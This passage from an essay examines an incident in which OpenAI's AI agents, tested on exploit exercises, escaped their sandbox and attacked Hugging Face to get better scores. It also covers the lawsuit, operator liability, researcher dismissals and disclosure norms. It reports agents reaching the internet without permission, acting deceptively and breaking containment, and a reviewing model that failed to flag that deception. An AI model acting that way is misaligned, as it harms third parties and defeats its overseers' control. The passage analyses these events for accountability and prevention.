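These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed the questions with the company, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and once failed to make clear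 that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The finding about motive may therefore present the agents somewhat too favorably, although only a very large error would hide a quite different aim.

A cheating agent can do as much damage to a server as a thief, but the motive matters more for prevention. If the agents had been trying to get customer data, OpenAI would need to find out where that aim came from. Since they were trying to get a better score, it should help to remove impossible exercises, use a secure sandbox and have a way to stop the run.

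### Who answers for an agent's attack

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders to end the practices, any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

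Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

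The state chose consumer protection and nuisance law. Hacking law would be a poor fit because the main federal offence requires somebody to access a computer intentionally without authorisation. An agent can't be a defendant, and nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, so nobody would be liable for the attack if intention were the only test.

OpenAI chose to run the agents, decided how to contain them and was the only party that could have stopped the run at its source. Hugging Face had no say in any of this. ExploitGym included some impossible exercises by mistake, but its makers didn't decide where OpenAI would run them or what the agents could reach. As the operator, OpenAI should therefore answer for the damage, at least if it could have foreseen that kind of attack and taken reasonable precautions.

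OpenAI has a partial defence, because it added restrictions after the trouble in early July and the agents then escaped through a previously unknown flaw. But it could have expected another attempt without predicting that particular flaw. In May, an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, and in June, staff had let a run continue after tracing suspicious activity to it. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

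OpenAI's conduct after the attack was better. It told Hugging Face within a day of detecting the activity, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised its help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Cooperation can reduce the damage and may reduce a penalty, but like Uber's agreement, it can't authorise the access afterwards.

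### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR could investigate the attack only because OpenAI gave it access and OpenAI employees answered its questions. In the autumn, a dispute began over what employees may tell an evaluator like METR.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Early reports said some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). On 9 October the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It didn't say which information or policies were involved.

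The researchers reject this account. Korbak says the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and he says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warn that how OpenAI talked about the dismissals has made staff afraid to disagree openly about safety.

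The public evidence isn't enough to determine which account is true, and both could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company had good reason to withhold. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, such as unfixed flaws and other companies' passwords. But an evaluator who hears only what management has approved can't check whether management is right.

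Three questions help to judge whether the employee acted responsibly: whether they had authority to speak to METR, whether they shared more than METR needed, and whether sharing the material could have hurt anyone outside the company. Telling an evaluator something in confidence is also very different from publishing it.

A company could prevent much of this trouble with a written agreement before an evaluator arrives. The agreement could name the employees who may speak freely, the few kinds of information they must hold back, and someone to ask when they are unsure. The company could still review the final text for secrets, as OpenAI did with METR's report, without controlling the conversations it draws on.

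OpenAI's vagueness does some harm even if the dismissals were justified. Other employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but they can't tell from the public statement what OpenAI counted as misconduct. A cautious employee may tell evaluators as little as possible.

### Objections to the marks

Critics have long said that the word "responsible" favours vendors. Vendors write the disclosure policies, decide which systems people may test and can declare a finding to be intended behaviour. A finder who complies may wait months while users stay exposed.

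One reply is that a finder doesn't need the vendor's approval to publish responsibly. A finder who reports a flaw, gives the vendor reasonable time to fix it and then warns users has acted responsibly, even if the vendor is furious. Vendors also have duties, including answering reports, fixing flaws and telling the people affected. The Uber payment shows why a vendor's satisfaction is a bad test of responsibility, since the company and the hackers both got what they wanted while the people whose data the hackers had copied were the last to hear about it.

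The criticism is stronger about permission. If an agent runs only on the vendor's servers, the vendor can block outside tests or allow them only on narrow terms. One reader who commented on METR's investigation objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted neutral investigators to have the access and independence that the US transport safety board has after a crash. The reader suggested that if companies wouldn't agree, the law could require it after sufficiently serious incidents. Such a law would remove the vendor's veto without permitting everyone to attack its servers.

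Another objection is that a finder learns whether others accept their good faith only after the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe*, an opinion piece, argues that the Uber ruling made this worse because a company that receives a helpful report can no longer protect the finder by authorising their access afterwards.

That hurts honest finders who didn't ask first. But McKeown points out that retroactive changes could also hurt them. If a company could grant permission after the event, it could also withdraw it, and a test that was legal at the time might become a crime. When authorisation is fixed at the moment of access, a vendor who dislikes the result can't take back the permission it gave. The court left open whether a bug bounty can grant that permission in advance.

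Finders can reduce the uncertainty by getting written permission, planning the test, using decoy files and keeping a log, which gives them evidence from before anyone knew the outcome. Whoever judges them should ask what they could reasonably have known at the time, because luck can make a careful test go wrong or a careless one end harmlessly.
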